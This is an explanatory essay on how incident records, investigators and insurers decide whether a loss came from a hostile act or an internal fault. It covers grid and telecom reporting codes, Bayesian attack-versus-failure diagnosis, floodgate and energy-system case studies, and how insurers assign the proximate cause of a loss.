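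The new codes use different tests for physical and cyber security incidents. NERC defines a physical security incident by "intentional activity", such as shooting at insulators, removing bolts from a tower or setting off a bomb, while a cyber security incident requires a malicious act. The first test concerns intent and the second concerns objective, which Avižienis and colleagues treated as separate viewpoints. If a prankster caused an outage like the one in Linz on an American line, the line's owner could enter it as a physical security incident without finding out why he did it. This rule is easy to apply, but the total will include outages caused by people who meant no harm to the grid.

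Under NERC's codes, mistakes by the owner's staff and contractors are "human error", and a lorry hitting a pylon is "foreign interference". Arson is less clear, because NERC also has a code for outages caused by fire or smoke and does not specify whether to use it for fires that somebody set. If some companies choose "fire", the count of physical attacks will be too low.

NERC asks for two causes when an outage is more than momentary. The initiating cause started the outage, and the sustained cause contributed to the longest part of it. If lightning strikes a line and a circuit breaker then fails, the owner enters lightning first and failed substation equipment second. The same method works when gunfire starts an outage and a jammed breaker prolongs it. Recording both causes preserves more information about a loss with adversarial and internal causes than the US Navy's exemption of the fighter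 that rolled off the USS Harry S. Truman.

The second code, for the sustained cause, does not always show whether equipment failed on its own or was damaged by something external. In one of NERC's examples, a tornado knocks down a wooden pole, and the owner enters weather as the initiating cause and failed circuit equipment as the sustained cause, even though the pole may have been sound. By the same reasoning, an analyst who looks only at sustained causes will see an equipment failure when a bomb topples a sound tower.

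NERC has a shorter list of codes for outages that operators start themselves, and none refers to an attack. If a company switches off a line because someone has threatened to bomb it, the closest code is "emergency", which covers danger to people and equipment, so NERC's data would not link the outage to a hostile act.

The owner enters "unknown" if nobody has found the cause and "other" if the cause is known but not listed. Like the Navy's old codes for missing aircraft, the separate "unknown" entry lets an analyst give a range for the number of attacks.

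Until recently these data also showed little about how badly outages affected customers. NERC began collecting lost-load figures in January 2026, along with locations and finer codes for equipment failures, according to *TADS Load Loss Reporting* (2025), a notice from Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas. Unlike lightning, saboteurs can target the lines whose loss does the most damage, so hostile acts may account for a larger share of lost load than of outages.

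### The Energy Department's emergency form

Companies must also report serious disturbances to the U.S. Department of Energy on form DOE-417, the *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*. They have one hour to report a physical attack that causes a major interruption, six hours to report an attack that could have affected the grid's reliability, and until at least the next day to report many other events. A final report is due within 72 hours of the incident.

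The form has 14 main boxes for the cause, and the company ticks all that apply. Six concern possible hostile acts: physical attack, threat of physical attack, vandalism, theft, suspicious activity and cyber event. Physical attack has further boxes for gunfire, arson and explosives. A company can tick both "physical attack" and "transmission equipment failure", but the form has no place to indicate which mattered more.

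The U.S. Department of Energy's instructions for the form define a physical attack as one "suspected of being a deliberate attack or sabotage" that disrupts operations or was meant to harm national security. Vandalism covers damage not classed as an attack or theft. Companies also report threats, trespassers and drones over a substation, even if no customer loses power. Counting every form with a box ticked for hostile activity therefore gives the number of alarms, which may be much higher than the number of losses.

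The form can also miss events. *NERC cyber security incident reporting is obscuring the truth*, an article on the website of the automation magazine Control, argues that companies failed to identify many control system incidents as cyber incidents in their 2022 reports. But the article uses "cyber incident" for accidents as well as attacks. Another Control article says two disturbances were unintentional but still criticises NERC for not labelling them cyber incidents, arguing that someone could have caused them maliciously.

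NERC's standards define a cyber security incident more narrowly. Texas RE's *Cyber Security Incidents* explains that the term means a malicious act or suspicious event that affects, or is aimed at, certain protected systems. A faulty clock setting that nobody finds suspicious is outside the definition. An attacker could exploit the same weakness, which is a good reason to record it as a latent weakness, but recording it as an attack would defeat the purpose of counting attacks. NERC could track both weaknesses and attacks by using one field for whether a computer system was involved and another for whether anyone meant harm.

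### Telecoms: counting incidents or counting user hours

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, collects reports of serious telecoms incidents from national authorities and sorts them into four root causes: system failures, human errors, natural phenomena and malicious actions. The first two correspond roughly to internal causes.

ENISA publishes each cause's share in two ways, by number of incidents and by user hours lost. User hours are the number of affected users multiplied by the length of the outage. Suppose thieves steal a copper cable and cut off 400 households for a day, and an engineer's wrong command disconnects two million customers for three hours. Malicious action and human error have equal shares by number of incidents, but the theft accounts for 9,600 lost user hours and the command for six million.

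In ENISA's figures for 2021, human errors caused 23 per cent of incidents but 91 per cent of the user hours lost, leaving 9 per cent for all other causes. The average human error therefore led to the loss of about 34 times as many user hours as the average incident from all other causes combined. System failures were the most common cause of incidents. Malicious actions caused 8 per cent of incidents, twice their share in 2020.

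One event probably explains much of the gap. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres, and WhatsApp went down with them for about six hours. An outage that large can determine a year's ranking, which may change the next year even if engineers make mistakes just as often. Incident counts are steadier and better for estimating how often each cause occurs. User hours measure the harm from each cause, but a small malicious share in a quiet year is weak evidence of how much harm a successful attack on a large network would do.

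### Suspicion first, cause later

Since October 2024, the EU's NIS2 directive has governed incident reporting by telecoms companies, energy suppliers, hospitals and many other organisations. Under Article 23, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". It must send a fuller notification with a first assessment within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident. The final report is due a month after that notification and must include the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident.

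Authorities need to hear about a suspected attack early because the attacker may already be inside other companies' networks. They can warn those companies before anyone has proved anything, and if the suspicion is wrong, the companies have usually just done some unnecessary checks. Statisticians can wait for the final report. If a record had only one field for the cause, the company would have to either fill it in before the cause was established well enough for the statistics or wait until it was too late to warn others. The directive also provides that reporting an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability, which removes one reason to keep quiet about a suspicion.

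The American form DOE-417 also has two stages, but its final report is due much sooner, within 72 hours. That would not have been enough time to explain the FAA's ground stop or the Heathrow substation fire. A cause marked "final" may therefore be little more than a first impression, although companies can update the report when they learn more.

A record that keeps both answers can also show how reliable early suspicions are. Take an invented regulator that receives 100 early warnings:

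| | Final cause malicious | Final cause not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice suspected at first | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Malice not suspected at first | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The malicious share fell from 20 to 16 per cent, but 12 of the 100 labels changed, eight from malicious to non-malicious and four the other way. Two in five suspicions were therefore wrong, and a quarter of the real attacks had not aroused suspicion at first. The regulator could not calculate these error rates if companies overwrote their early warnings with the final cause.

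No regulator appears to publish such a table for real incidents, so the rate of revision is unknown. First explanations have erred both towards malice and away from it. Cloudflare briefly believed it was under attack in November 2025, and Russian officials first suggested a bird strike for flight 8243. But people remember such cases because the first explanation was wrong, so these examples can't show how often first explanations are right.

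| Record | How it treats malicious acts | Who assigns the code | Unknown causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing accident summary | Leaves them out | Boeing, using ICAO and CAST categories | Leaves them out until investigators determine the cause |
| CAST/ICAO taxonomy | "Security related", alone or with other categories | ICAO's study group, in its yearly review | Separate category |
| NERC outage data | Physical and cyber codes among 18 | Owner of the line or transformer | Separate code, distinct from "other" |
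| Form DOE-417 | Six of 14 main boxes; several allowed | Reporting company | Separate box; updates possible |
| ENISA telecoms statistics | One of four root causes | Companies and national authorities | No category among the four |
| NIS2 reports | Suspicion within 24 hours, probable cause later | Reporting company | Early warning needs only a suspicion |

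## How investigators decide whether one failure was an attack

A company can report a suspected attack within 24 hours on slight evidence, but an investigator must later decide what caused the failure. Suppose a pump stops and a technician finds strange traffic on the network that controls it. Attackers and faulty routers can both cause such traffic. The investigator has to compare how common attacks and router faults are, and how often each produces traffic like this.

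### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule combines these two considerations. If A is an attack, F is a technical failure and E is the evidence, then:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | F) × P(F)]

P(A) is the base rate, the share of such faults that are attacks. P(E | A) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the fault was an attack. The investigator wants P(A | E), the probability that the fault was an attack given the evidence.

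Suppose that 2 per cent of faults of a certain kind are attacks, and that a sign appears in 60 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of technical failures. Out of 1,000 faults, 20 are attacks, and 12 of those show the sign. The other 980 are technical failures, and 49 of those show it. So 12 of the 61 faults with the sign are attacks, or about 20 per cent. The share is this low, even though the sign is twelve times as common in attacks as in technical failures, because technical failures outnumber attacks by 49 to one.

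The calculation is simpler in odds. The investigator multiplies the odds of an attack before the evidence, 1 to 49, by the ratio of 12 and gets 12 to 49. She would need evidence more than 49 times as common in attacks as in internal failures to make an attack more likely than not. A second sign as strong as the first would raise the probability to 75 per cent, but only if the two signs are independent once the cause is known. If one broken router can produce both strange traffic and a garbled log, the log adds little evidence of an attack.

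The table applies the same sign to different base rates.

| Share of faults that are attacks | Probability of attack if the sign is present | Probability of attack if the sign is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 8% | 51% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |

The base rate can also change quickly. When the malicious share of ENISA's telecoms incidents doubled from 4 to 8 per cent in a year, the probability of an attack given this sign would have risen from 33 to 51 per cent.

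Investigators usually take the base rate from loss records or ask experts for it. Abbas, Chockalingam and colleagues note in *A Prototype Tool for Distinguishing Attacks and Technical Failures* that operators who see abnormal behaviour in a control system usually diagnose a technical failure, because failures are more common than attacks. This is a sensible starting point, but it can reinforce itself. If operators rarely look for attacks, few attacks enter the records, and the low count becomes a reason not to look next time.

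The investigator also has to choose which past faults to compare the failure with. Ordinary outages are a poor comparison for the Rhineland generating units that dropped out hours after an attack elsewhere in Germany. The base rate of attacks must be higher on such a day, but there are too few similar days to say how much higher.

Whether a 20 per cent probability of an attack is enough depends on the decision. If missing an attack does ten times as much harm as needlessly disconnecting a healthy network, it makes sense to disconnect whenever the probability is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. A court would require a much higher probability. A clerk who enters the likelier cause for each of the 61 faults in the example will record 61 technical failures and no attacks, which is one reason statisticians have separate methods for causes that remain uncertain.

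### The attack-failure distinguisher

Most investigations turn up several pieces of evidence, some of which conflict. In *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams*, Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues proposed the attack-failure distinguisher, a method for weighing such evidence together in industrial control systems. These systems are the computers, sensors and motors that run plants and waterworks. The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with a table of probabilities and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another.

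The middle node is the cause of the problem, either an intentional attack or an accidental technical failure. The nodes above it are contributory factors, such as a sensor that strangers can easily reach. The nodes below it are observations, including the results of tests an operator runs after noticing the problem. In Bayes's rule, the contributory factors set the base rate for this equipment, and the observations are the evidence.

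An early version of the model, in Chockalingam's doctoral thesis, had a third cause, "others", for cases such as an operator installing a sensor in the wrong place. The later model for floodgates has only two causes, attack and technical failure. If a misplaced sensor gives wrong readings, the probabilities of those two still add up to 100 per cent, although neither was the cause.

*Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to floodgates in the Netherlands. In its example, an operator notices that the water level reported by a sensor differs from the level on a physical scale. Such an error can make a gate close unnecessarily, which holds up cargo ships, or open at the wrong time, which can cause a flood. The operator can repair or replace a failed sensor, but if someone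 is falsifying the readings, a new sensor will be just as exposed to the attacker.

The team held a workshop with five specialists and collected nine usable questionnaires to identify contributory factors and useful tests. The answers produced 14 groups of factors. Each factor is either present or absent, so the table for the middle node would have needed 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. To shrink the table, the team merged related factors until eight remained, which left 256 combinations.

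Five of the eight factors make an attack more likely: easy physical access, easy network access, software in the sensor, missing firmware updates and no check on the integrity of the sensor's data. The other three make a technical failure more likely: poor maintenance, a lack of shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to bad weather, passing ships or organisms growing on the sensor.

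The operator can make nine observations, including whether a second sensor also gives wrong readings, whether the control network has suspicious traffic, whether the cable has deteriorated, and whether the readings become correct after someone cleans the sensor.

### Probabilities from experts

Nobody can reliably estimate 256 probabilities one after another. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2023), in *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks*, reduce the work with a DeMorgan model, a formula for combining factors that push in opposite directions. For the floodgate it is:

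P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀)(1 − v₁)…(1 − v₅)] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)

Each v from v₁ to v₅ is the probability that an attack is the cause when only that factor is present. Each d is the probability that a factor favouring failure, if present, keeps the answer at "technical failure". The number v₀ allows for attacks that none of the listed factors explains. The analyst leaves out the term for any factor that is absent. Experts need to supply only nine numbers for the middle node, and the formula gives the remaining probabilities.

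The 2021 paper lists some of the resulting probabilities. All rows below assume that the five factors favouring an attack are present and that the operator has not yet run any tests.

| Factors favouring failure | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Poor maintenance | 0.24 |
| Poor maintenance, no shielding | 0.09 |
| Poor maintenance, no shielding, exposed location | 0.02 |

When a sensor gives a wrong reading, learning that it was poorly maintained by itself cuts the probability of an attack to a quarter. Poorly maintained sensors break down more often, so a breakdown becomes a more likely cause of the wrong reading.

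Ten specialists in the safety or security of Dutch water systems supplied the numbers, five in a workshop and five by questionnaire. The team asked them to consider a floodgate of very high criticality under a "substantial" threat, and phrased its questions in words instead of mathematical notation. The experts answered on a scale that paired verbal labels with numbers. Those in the workshop answered alone first and then discussed their differences, but the moderator did not press them to agree, since this could have biased the answers. The team averaged the answers with equal weights. Four experts had left a question without a valid answer, and the team excluded only the missing answers and kept the rest of their responses.

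Averaging experts' answers is easy to defend when there is no good reason to trust one expert more than another, but it can hide a disagreement that an operator would want to know about. Chockalingam and colleagues published the spread of answers for five variables, which was narrow for most of them. They withheld the raw answers because the information was sensitive.

### What the floodgate model leaves unproven

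Five experts reviewed the diagram and saw nothing to add or change. The team then ran the complete model on two invented scenarios. In the first, strangers could not easily reach the sensor, maintenance was poor, the cable had deteriorated, and cleaning corrected the readings. The model gave technical failure as the more likely cause. In the second, the sensor was well maintained but easy to reach, and a second sensor was also wrong. The model gave an attack as the more likely cause.

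These results show that the model behaves as its builders intended. They are weak evidence that it would identify the correct cause of a failure at a real floodgate, because nobody had independently established the true cause in either scenario. Both scenarios were also easy, because most of the evidence in each supported one cause. An operator needs more help when the evidence conflicts, as with a neglected sensor that is also easy to reach and sits on a network with suspicious traffic.

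Chockalingam and colleagues had no real floodgate, suitable test installation, or incident data. Specialists in the Dutch water sector told them that the sector's systems had suffered few or no cyberattacks, and the reports on both attacks and failures were confidential. The model's base rate and the strength of each piece of evidence are therefore opinions. The researchers say it is still unclear how much confidence an operator should have in the result.

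Small errors in such opinions can matter. In the worked example, if an expert says that a sign appears in 5 per cent of technical failures but the true figure is 10 per cent, correcting the error lowers the probability of an attack from 20 to 11 per cent. If the expert instead says that the sign appears in 60 per cent of attacks but the true figure is 90 per cent, the correction raises the probability only from 20 to 27 per cent. When attacks are rare, investigators especially need to know how often ordinary breakdowns look suspicious, which maintenance staff could measure without waiting for an attack.

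The diagram also treats the nine observations as independent once the cause is known. That is doubtful for suspicious traffic and abnormalities in other components, since an intruder who causes one will often cause the other. If they tend to occur together, the model counts much of the same evidence twice and gives an overconfident answer.

Abbas and colleagues built a prototype program that updates the model's probabilities from a database of past attacks and failures. Data would gradually replace expert opinion, but an organisation that has recorded no attacks would still have to rely on its experts for the attack half of the comparison.

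### Comparing logs with measurements

Another approach traces where a wrong value first appeared and relies less on estimated probabilities. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for small energy sources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries, which grid companies coordinate through software. Protective devices miss some faults in these systems. In weak sunlight, for example, the current from a short circuit between two lines may be too small to melt a fuse. An operator may therefore see an abnormal reading without any alarm to explain it.

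The method compares three records of the same measurement: the value captured at the device, the value in the network message, and the value in the software's log. If all three match but the value is far outside its normal range, a physical fault is the likely cause. If the message differs from the device but matches the log, someone may have changed the value on its way to the software (false data injection). If the incoming value is sound but a wrong one appears during the software's calculations, this suggests memory corruption, in which an attacker overwrites part of a running program's memory.

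The analyst needs a map of the program to find where the value changed. Ahsan and colleagues start from the variable that holds the suspect measurement, then trace it back to its inputs and forward to the commands it affects. They then remove the less important steps, which reduced the map from 57 nodes to 41 in their example. An algorithm compares the records at each remaining step with known patterns. A human analyst still chooses which paths to examine and draws the final conclusion.

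The team tried the method on five cases, using a publicly available program for managing energy devices and a log of normal measurements from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

| Case | True cause | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical fault | Three matching records, value far outside the normal range | Fault |
| 2 | False data injection | Device record differs from message and log | False data injection |
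| 3 | Memory corruption | Normal input, wrong value later in the program | Memory corruption |
| 4 | Memory corruption | Slightly unusual input, wrong value later in the program | Memory corruption |
| 5 | Physical fault, with a message altered by an attacker | Device record differs from message and log | False data injection (wrong) |

In the fifth case, a fault had pushed a measurement to about 1.97 million. An attacker then changed the message to 1.90 million, so the three records no longer matched. The pattern for a fault requires them to match, so the analyst blamed the attacker for a failure that would have happened anyway. The analyst was right that there was an intruder on the network, but assumed that the intruder's action had caused the failure.

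Ahsan and colleagues created the events themselves and chose the fifth case to show how the method could fail, so four correct answers out of five do not mean the method is 80 per cent accurate. They give no accuracy figures and plan to develop a larger benchmark with an industry partner.

The team also did not test whether the method can recognise a software bug, an important kind of internal cause, because both faults in its cases were physical. A bug in the calculations could presumably produce the same wrong value as memory corruption, and a faulty communications device could alter a message much as an intruder would. An analyst who followed the patterns would then record an attack.

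### Classifiers trained on past disturbances

Some researchers instead train a program on examples of faults and attacks to tell them apart. Ahsan and colleagues describe one such classifier, a neural network trained on past outage data from protective relays and fault indicators. It sorts disturbances into physical faults and several kinds of attack, including replay attacks, in which an intruder resends old data. Ahsan and colleagues object that such classifiers have few attacks to learn from and that their outputs are hard to explain.

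Because attacks are rare, a classifier's accuracy is also hard to interpret. If 2 per cent of disturbances are attacks, a program that calls every disturbance a fault is right 98 per cent of the time. If a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of attacks and 95 per cent of faults, then 95 per cent of its attack warnings are right on laboratory data in which half the disturbances are attacks. On a grid where only 2 per cent are attacks, the same classifier's attack warnings are right 28 per cent of the time.

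The test result also depends on which attacks the researchers use. If they divide their recordings at random, the training data will probably include every type of attack, and a high score shows only that the classifier can recognise further examples of those types. To find out how it handles a new type, they have to keep all examples of at least one type out of the training data. Even that test is optimistic, because the same team usually designed all the attacks using the same equipment.

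### Attacks disguised as faults

Engineers can learn from past breakdowns how often metal fatigue leaves each kind of mark, because the marks are much the same whether or not anyone is looking for them. An attacker, however, can find out which signs investigators look for and avoid leaving them.

In the worked example, the sign was missing from 8 of the 20 attacks and 931 of the 980 technical failures. An investigator who looks for the sign and doesn't find it should therefore lower the probability of an attack from 2 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If attackers learn to erase the sign, so that only one attack in ten shows it, its absence lowers the probability only to 1.9 per cent. Its presence also becomes less informative, raising the probability to just 4 per cent.

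The investigator rarely knows which of these situations she is in. Records of past attacks can mislead her because they contain only the attacks that someone recognised. If careless attackers are easier to catch, the 60 per cent in the example describes careless attackers. Finding no trace of an attack is therefore stronger evidence that no careless attacker was involved than that no skilled one was.

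Attackers can also imitate a fault. Someone who had studied the floodgate model could choose a badly maintained sensor in an exposed place and stop falsifying its readings when a technician came to clean it. The poor maintenance and the apparent recovery would both count as evidence of a technical failure. An attacker could also defeat the comparison of logs by altering the reading inside the measuring device, before anything recorded it. The three records would then show the same abnormal value, as they would after a physical fault.

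Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack that could be mistaken for ordinary equipment failure. It interfered with the centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the control system showed normal readings. Centrifuges are delicate and also break down without sabotage, so anyone who relied on the control system's data and the usual rate of breakdowns would have had good reason to suspect poor parts or bad workmanship.

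An attacker may be able to falsify one measurement but will find it much harder to falsify several independent ones consistently. The floodgate operator noticed the wrong reading by comparing the sensor with a physical scale, which nobody can alter over a network. In a plant like the one Stuxnet attacked, a separate instrument for vibration or power consumption could show that a machine was not running as the control room believed. To hide this, the attacker would have to falsify that instrument's readings too and make them agree with the others from moment to moment.

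How much protection this gives depends on whether the measurements are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of falsifying any one of three instruments without being noticed. If each requires a separate break-in and the chances are independent, he succeeds with all three less than 3 per cent of the time. If all three send their data through the same gateway, he may need to break into only that gateway, and his chance is back to 30 per cent. Shared weaknesses can also mislead the investigator. In the floodgate model, wrong readings from a second sensor count as a sign of attack, but two sensors of the same age in the same dirty water may well fail together.

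An independent instrument can reveal that a displayed value is false, but the investigator must still find out why. A frozen display and a deliberate deception can both show a normal speed while a machine is running too fast. The pattern of the false readings may help to distinguish them, because a frozen display usually repeats a single value, whereas a replayed recording fluctuates like a live signal. Real measurements contain small random variations, so if an hour of readings matches an earlier hour digit for digit, a replay is much more likely than a broken sensor. A software error that sends stored data twice could produce the same match, so the investigator has to examine the program that sent the data to rule that out.

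## How a loss with both kinds of cause is charged

A mixed loss is one that needed both a hostile act and an internal fault. Charging the loss means deciding which of the two causes goes into the record, or which insurer pays. An investigator can establish every step of a mixed loss and still not know which cause code to enter.

Suppose a gang jams the satellite navigation of a $200,000 cargo drone to bring it down and steal its load. The drone has a backup system meant to fly it home using cameras and motion sensors, but a software update in the spring introduced a defect that shuts the backup down after a few seconds, and the drone crashes. A working backup would have flown the drone home. If the gang hadn't jammed it, the drone would have made its delivery and nobody would have noticed the defect.

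The obvious test of a cause is the counterfactual one of whether the loss would have happened without it. The jamming and the defect both pass, because removing either one would have saved the drone. A record-keeper who can enter only one cause therefore can't use this test to choose between them, and she can't weight them by importance either, since each made the difference to the whole loss. If it is uncertain whether a working backup would have coped, the test gives a probability (the probability of causation), but this can be close to 100 per cent for both causes.

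Losses without an attacker can have the same structure. In one case, an oil rig's legs broke off at sea, which led to an insurance dispute. According to the judgment, published by The National Archives, a crack could break a leg only if a "leg breaking" stress also occurred at the right moment.

The counterfactual test is still useful to engineers because fixing any cause that passes it would have saved the drone. Choosing between those causes requires another rule.

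### Charging the first cause

Couch and Lindell (2010), in *Study on Rotorcraft Safety and Survivability*, sorted American military helicopter accidents by whether the cause was human or non-human, such as a broken part. The services' safety centres had reported every causal factor in each accident. To simplify the count, Couch and Lindell kept only the first factor in the chain of events. In their example, an engine fails and the pilot then crashes because of poor landing technique. They class the accident as non-human because it probably would not have happened if the engine had kept running.

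This again applies the counterfactual test to only one of the two causes. Couch and Lindell also expect a pilot to be capable of the emergency procedure, so a good landing would probably have saved the helicopter too. The loss is charged to the engine only because the engine failed first.

Couch and Lindell set combat losses aside before applying this rule, including aircraft lost while evading a threat, much as the Navy did with the fighter that fell from the Truman. They therefore did not use the rule to separate hostile causes from internal ones. Anyone who extends it to mixed losses has to decide what can count as the first cause. The drone's defect dates from the spring and the jamming from the day of the crash, so the loss is internal if a dormant fault can be the first cause, and hostile if only an event in the final sequence can be.

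A latent weakness always predates the attack, so an analyst who counts dormant faults will code almost every loss with both kinds of cause as internal, while counting only events would make almost all of them hostile. The helicopter example supports counting only events, since the pilot's technique was presumably poor before the engine failed.

The first-cause rule suits statistics because each loss goes into one category, the categories add up to the total, and two clerks who agree on the order of events will enter the same code. The rule is less suitable for prevention. Couch and Lindell acknowledge that in many of the accidents they classed as non-human, later human errors made the damage or injuries worse. The totals omit those errors, so a reader would see a need for better engines but not for more practice at emergency landings.

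### Charging the proximate cause

Insurers often need a single cause because a policy covers some causes and excludes others. English law looks for the proximate cause, which judges in the nineteenth century took to mean mainly the cause closest in time to the loss. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that approach in 1918 in *Leyland Shipping Co Ltd v Norwich Union Fire Insurance Society Ltd*.

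A German submarine torpedoed a ship 25 miles from Le Havre. Tugs helped the ship into the port, where a gale bumped it against the quay. The harbour authorities feared that it would sink and block the quay, so they ordered it to a berth inside the outer breakwater. There it settled on the bottom at each low tide and floated again as the water rose. After two days its bulkheads gave way and it sank. The ship's insurance policy covered perils of the sea but excluded all consequences of hostilities.

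The Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate cause, so the insurers did not have to pay, even though the gale and the repeated groundings came later and the policy might have covered them. The proximate cause is the most effective one, and according to i-law's *Marine Cargo Insurance*, Lord Shaw said that treating it as the one nearest in time was "out of the question".

A much larger dispute followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when leasing companies could not recover aircraft from Russian airlines. The English High Court's press summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), puts the insured value at over $4.5 billion, for 147 aircraft and some engines and equipment. Each company had all-risks cover, which paid for any cause except listed war risks, and war-risks cover, which paid only for those. The listed risks include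 "any malicious act or act of sabotage", even in peacetime, as well as strikes and government seizure.

The all-risks insurers blamed the Russian state. The war-risks insurers denied that the aircraft were lost, and argued that any loss resulted from the airlines' commercial decisions. Butcher (2025), in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, ruled that the lessors lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export, and that the war-risks insurers had to pay. Which insurers had to pay also affected how much AerCap could recover on its claim for 116 of the aircraft, because its war-risks cover had a limit of $1.2 billion. Oddy, in *Russian aircraft policy claims high court denies permission to appeal*, writes that Butcher refused the war-risks insurers permission to appeal in September 2025 and ordered them to pay about $240 million in interest.

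The principles in the judgment would also apply to a technical fault, though neither side was blaming one. A court should choose the proximate cause as a businessperson with common sense would, not as a scientist or metaphysician. It should ask whether a cause made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of events. In rare cases, two causes are both proximate. If the policy covers one and excludes the other, the exclusion usually prevails.

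Butcher also considered losses with two causes, each sufficient alone. For example, an airline might have kept an aircraft even without the export ban, while the ban would have held the aircraft even if the airline had wanted to return it. Removing only one cause would not have prevented the loss, so neither passes the counterfactual test. Butcher expected such cases to be very rare and concluded that the exclusion would prevail in them too, though his decision did not depend on this.

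If the drone's owner had the same two kinds of cover, the war-risks insurer would probably pay for the whole loss, because the drone had flown for months with the defect and the jamming brought it down within minutes. The war-risks insurer could reply that jamming ordinarily just sends such a drone home. But if the court found only that both causes were proximate, the all-risks policy would still exclude loss from the malicious act. To avoid paying, the war-risks insurer would have to show that the defect was the only proximate cause.

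The proximate-cause rule suits decisions about insurance payments because it enforces the bargain the insurers made. A statistician who took cause codes from insurance claims would count most mixed losses as hostile, and the software defect would disappear from her figures. According to a commentary from i-law, the choice of proximate cause depends heavily on why someone is asking. For some purposes, the law may treat a person who leaves a house unlocked as having caused the theft. Similarly, a court hearing a claim against the drone's software supplier could attribute the same crash to the defect.

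### Splitting the bill

If the insurers cannot agree on the proximate cause, or nobody knows what happened, the loss tends to fall on the all-risks insurer. This is because the owner has to show only that the loss was accidental, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Under *Merx Policy Annexe 1 Part 3* (2025), which the Judiciary of England and Wales published with the judgment, an aircraft that disappears counts as an all-risks loss after 48 hours without news, unless there is some evidence of a war risk.

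Insurers can argue for years about what counts as evidence while the airline waits to be paid for its lost aircraft. Lloyd's Market Association's *50/50 Provisional Claims Settlement Clause* (2021) deals with this delay by having the two groups of insurers each advance half of an agreed amount, without admitting liability. It applies if both groups accept that one of them owes the money but have not settled which within 21 days of the loss. They must agree within 12 months of the advance to refer the matter to arbitration in London. Once the arbitrator decides, or the insurers settle, the liable group repays the other's half with simple interest.

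For the drone, each group would advance $100,000. If an arbitrator later charged the loss to the jamming, the war-risks insurers would repay the other group its $100,000, plus $4,000 for each year at an interest rate of 4 per cent. The clause does not establish that each cause contributed half. Lloyd's Market Association's *Agreement for the Provisional Settlement of Certain Insurance Claims* (2025), a template for using the clause, makes the payment to the owner final but keeps the division between insurers provisional until a "Final Allocation". It also requires the owner to keep helping the insurers investigate the cause after the claim is paid.

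Insurers split the $100 million claim for the Malaysia Airlines aircraft that disappeared as flight MH370 in March 2014. The war-risks insurers paid half because the cause remained uncertain, according to The Insurance Insider's *War market splits Malaysia Airlines claim with all-risk*. The insurers later went to private arbitration, the publication reported in *AGCS and Atrium take Malaysia Airlines MH370 claim dispute to arbitration*. Its *MH370 $110mn hull claim to fall on aviation war market* reported that the war-risks insurers were set to absorb the claim.

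That outcome is weak evidence that someone brought the aircraft down deliberately. Insurers can settle to avoid further legal costs, and an arbitrator has to choose a policy even if the evidence is thin. A record-keeper who changed MH370's cause code from unknown to hostile because of who paid would be treating a commercial settlement as an investigator's finding. The 50/50 clause is meant to pay owners quickly, and its equal split does not belong in loss statistics.

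### Recording every cause

An organisation can instead record all the causes and decide later how to divide them. Engineers can organise them in an attack-fault tree, a diagram with the loss at the top and the events that could lead to it below. These events include component failures, as in safety engineers' fault trees, and steps an attacker takes. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

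The drone might crash if its battery fails, if a bullet breaks a rotor, or if it loses both satellite navigation and its backup. It can lose satellite navigation to jamming or to a solar flare. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that causes the loss and contains nothing superfluous, so that removing any one event from it would prevent the loss. This tree has four:

| Minimal cut set | Kind of cause |
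|---|---|
| Battery failure | Internal |
| Bullet | Hostile |
| Jamming and backup defect | Hostile and internal |
| Solar flare and backup defect | Natural and internal |

Jamming, the backup defect and a battery failure together would also bring the drone down, but they are not a minimal cut set because the battery failure is enough on its own. Repairing the backup would prevent crashes from both jamming and solar flares, while arresting the gang would prevent only those from jamming. The tree is therefore useful for prevention, but an engineer also needs to know how often each event occurs before deciding what to repair first.

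A statistician may still want the shares of each loss to add up to one. She can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. Here the players are the causes present when the loss occurred. For every possible order of the causes, she adds them one at a time and notes which one first completes a cut set. A cause's share is the fraction of orders in which it does so.

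Jamming and one defect can occur in two orders. Whichever comes second completes the set, so each cause completes it in one of the two orders and is assigned half of the loss.

Now suppose the drone also carried a parachute that would have saved it, but the parachute was packed wrongly. The crash needed the jamming, the backup defect and the badly packed parachute. These three causes can be arranged in six orders, and in each order the last cause completes the set. Each cause comes last in two orders, so it gets a third of the loss. The hostile share has fallen from a half to a third because the attack needed a second weakness to cause the crash.

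The shares can be unequal. Suppose there was no parachute, and the backup had two faults, either of which would have disabled it. The jamming then completes a cut set in four of the six orders, and each fault does so in one, so the jamming gets two thirds and each fault gets one sixth. The counterfactual test would identify only the jamming, because repairing one fault would have left the other. An engineer who relied on that test might repair neither fault, although repairing both would have saved the drone.

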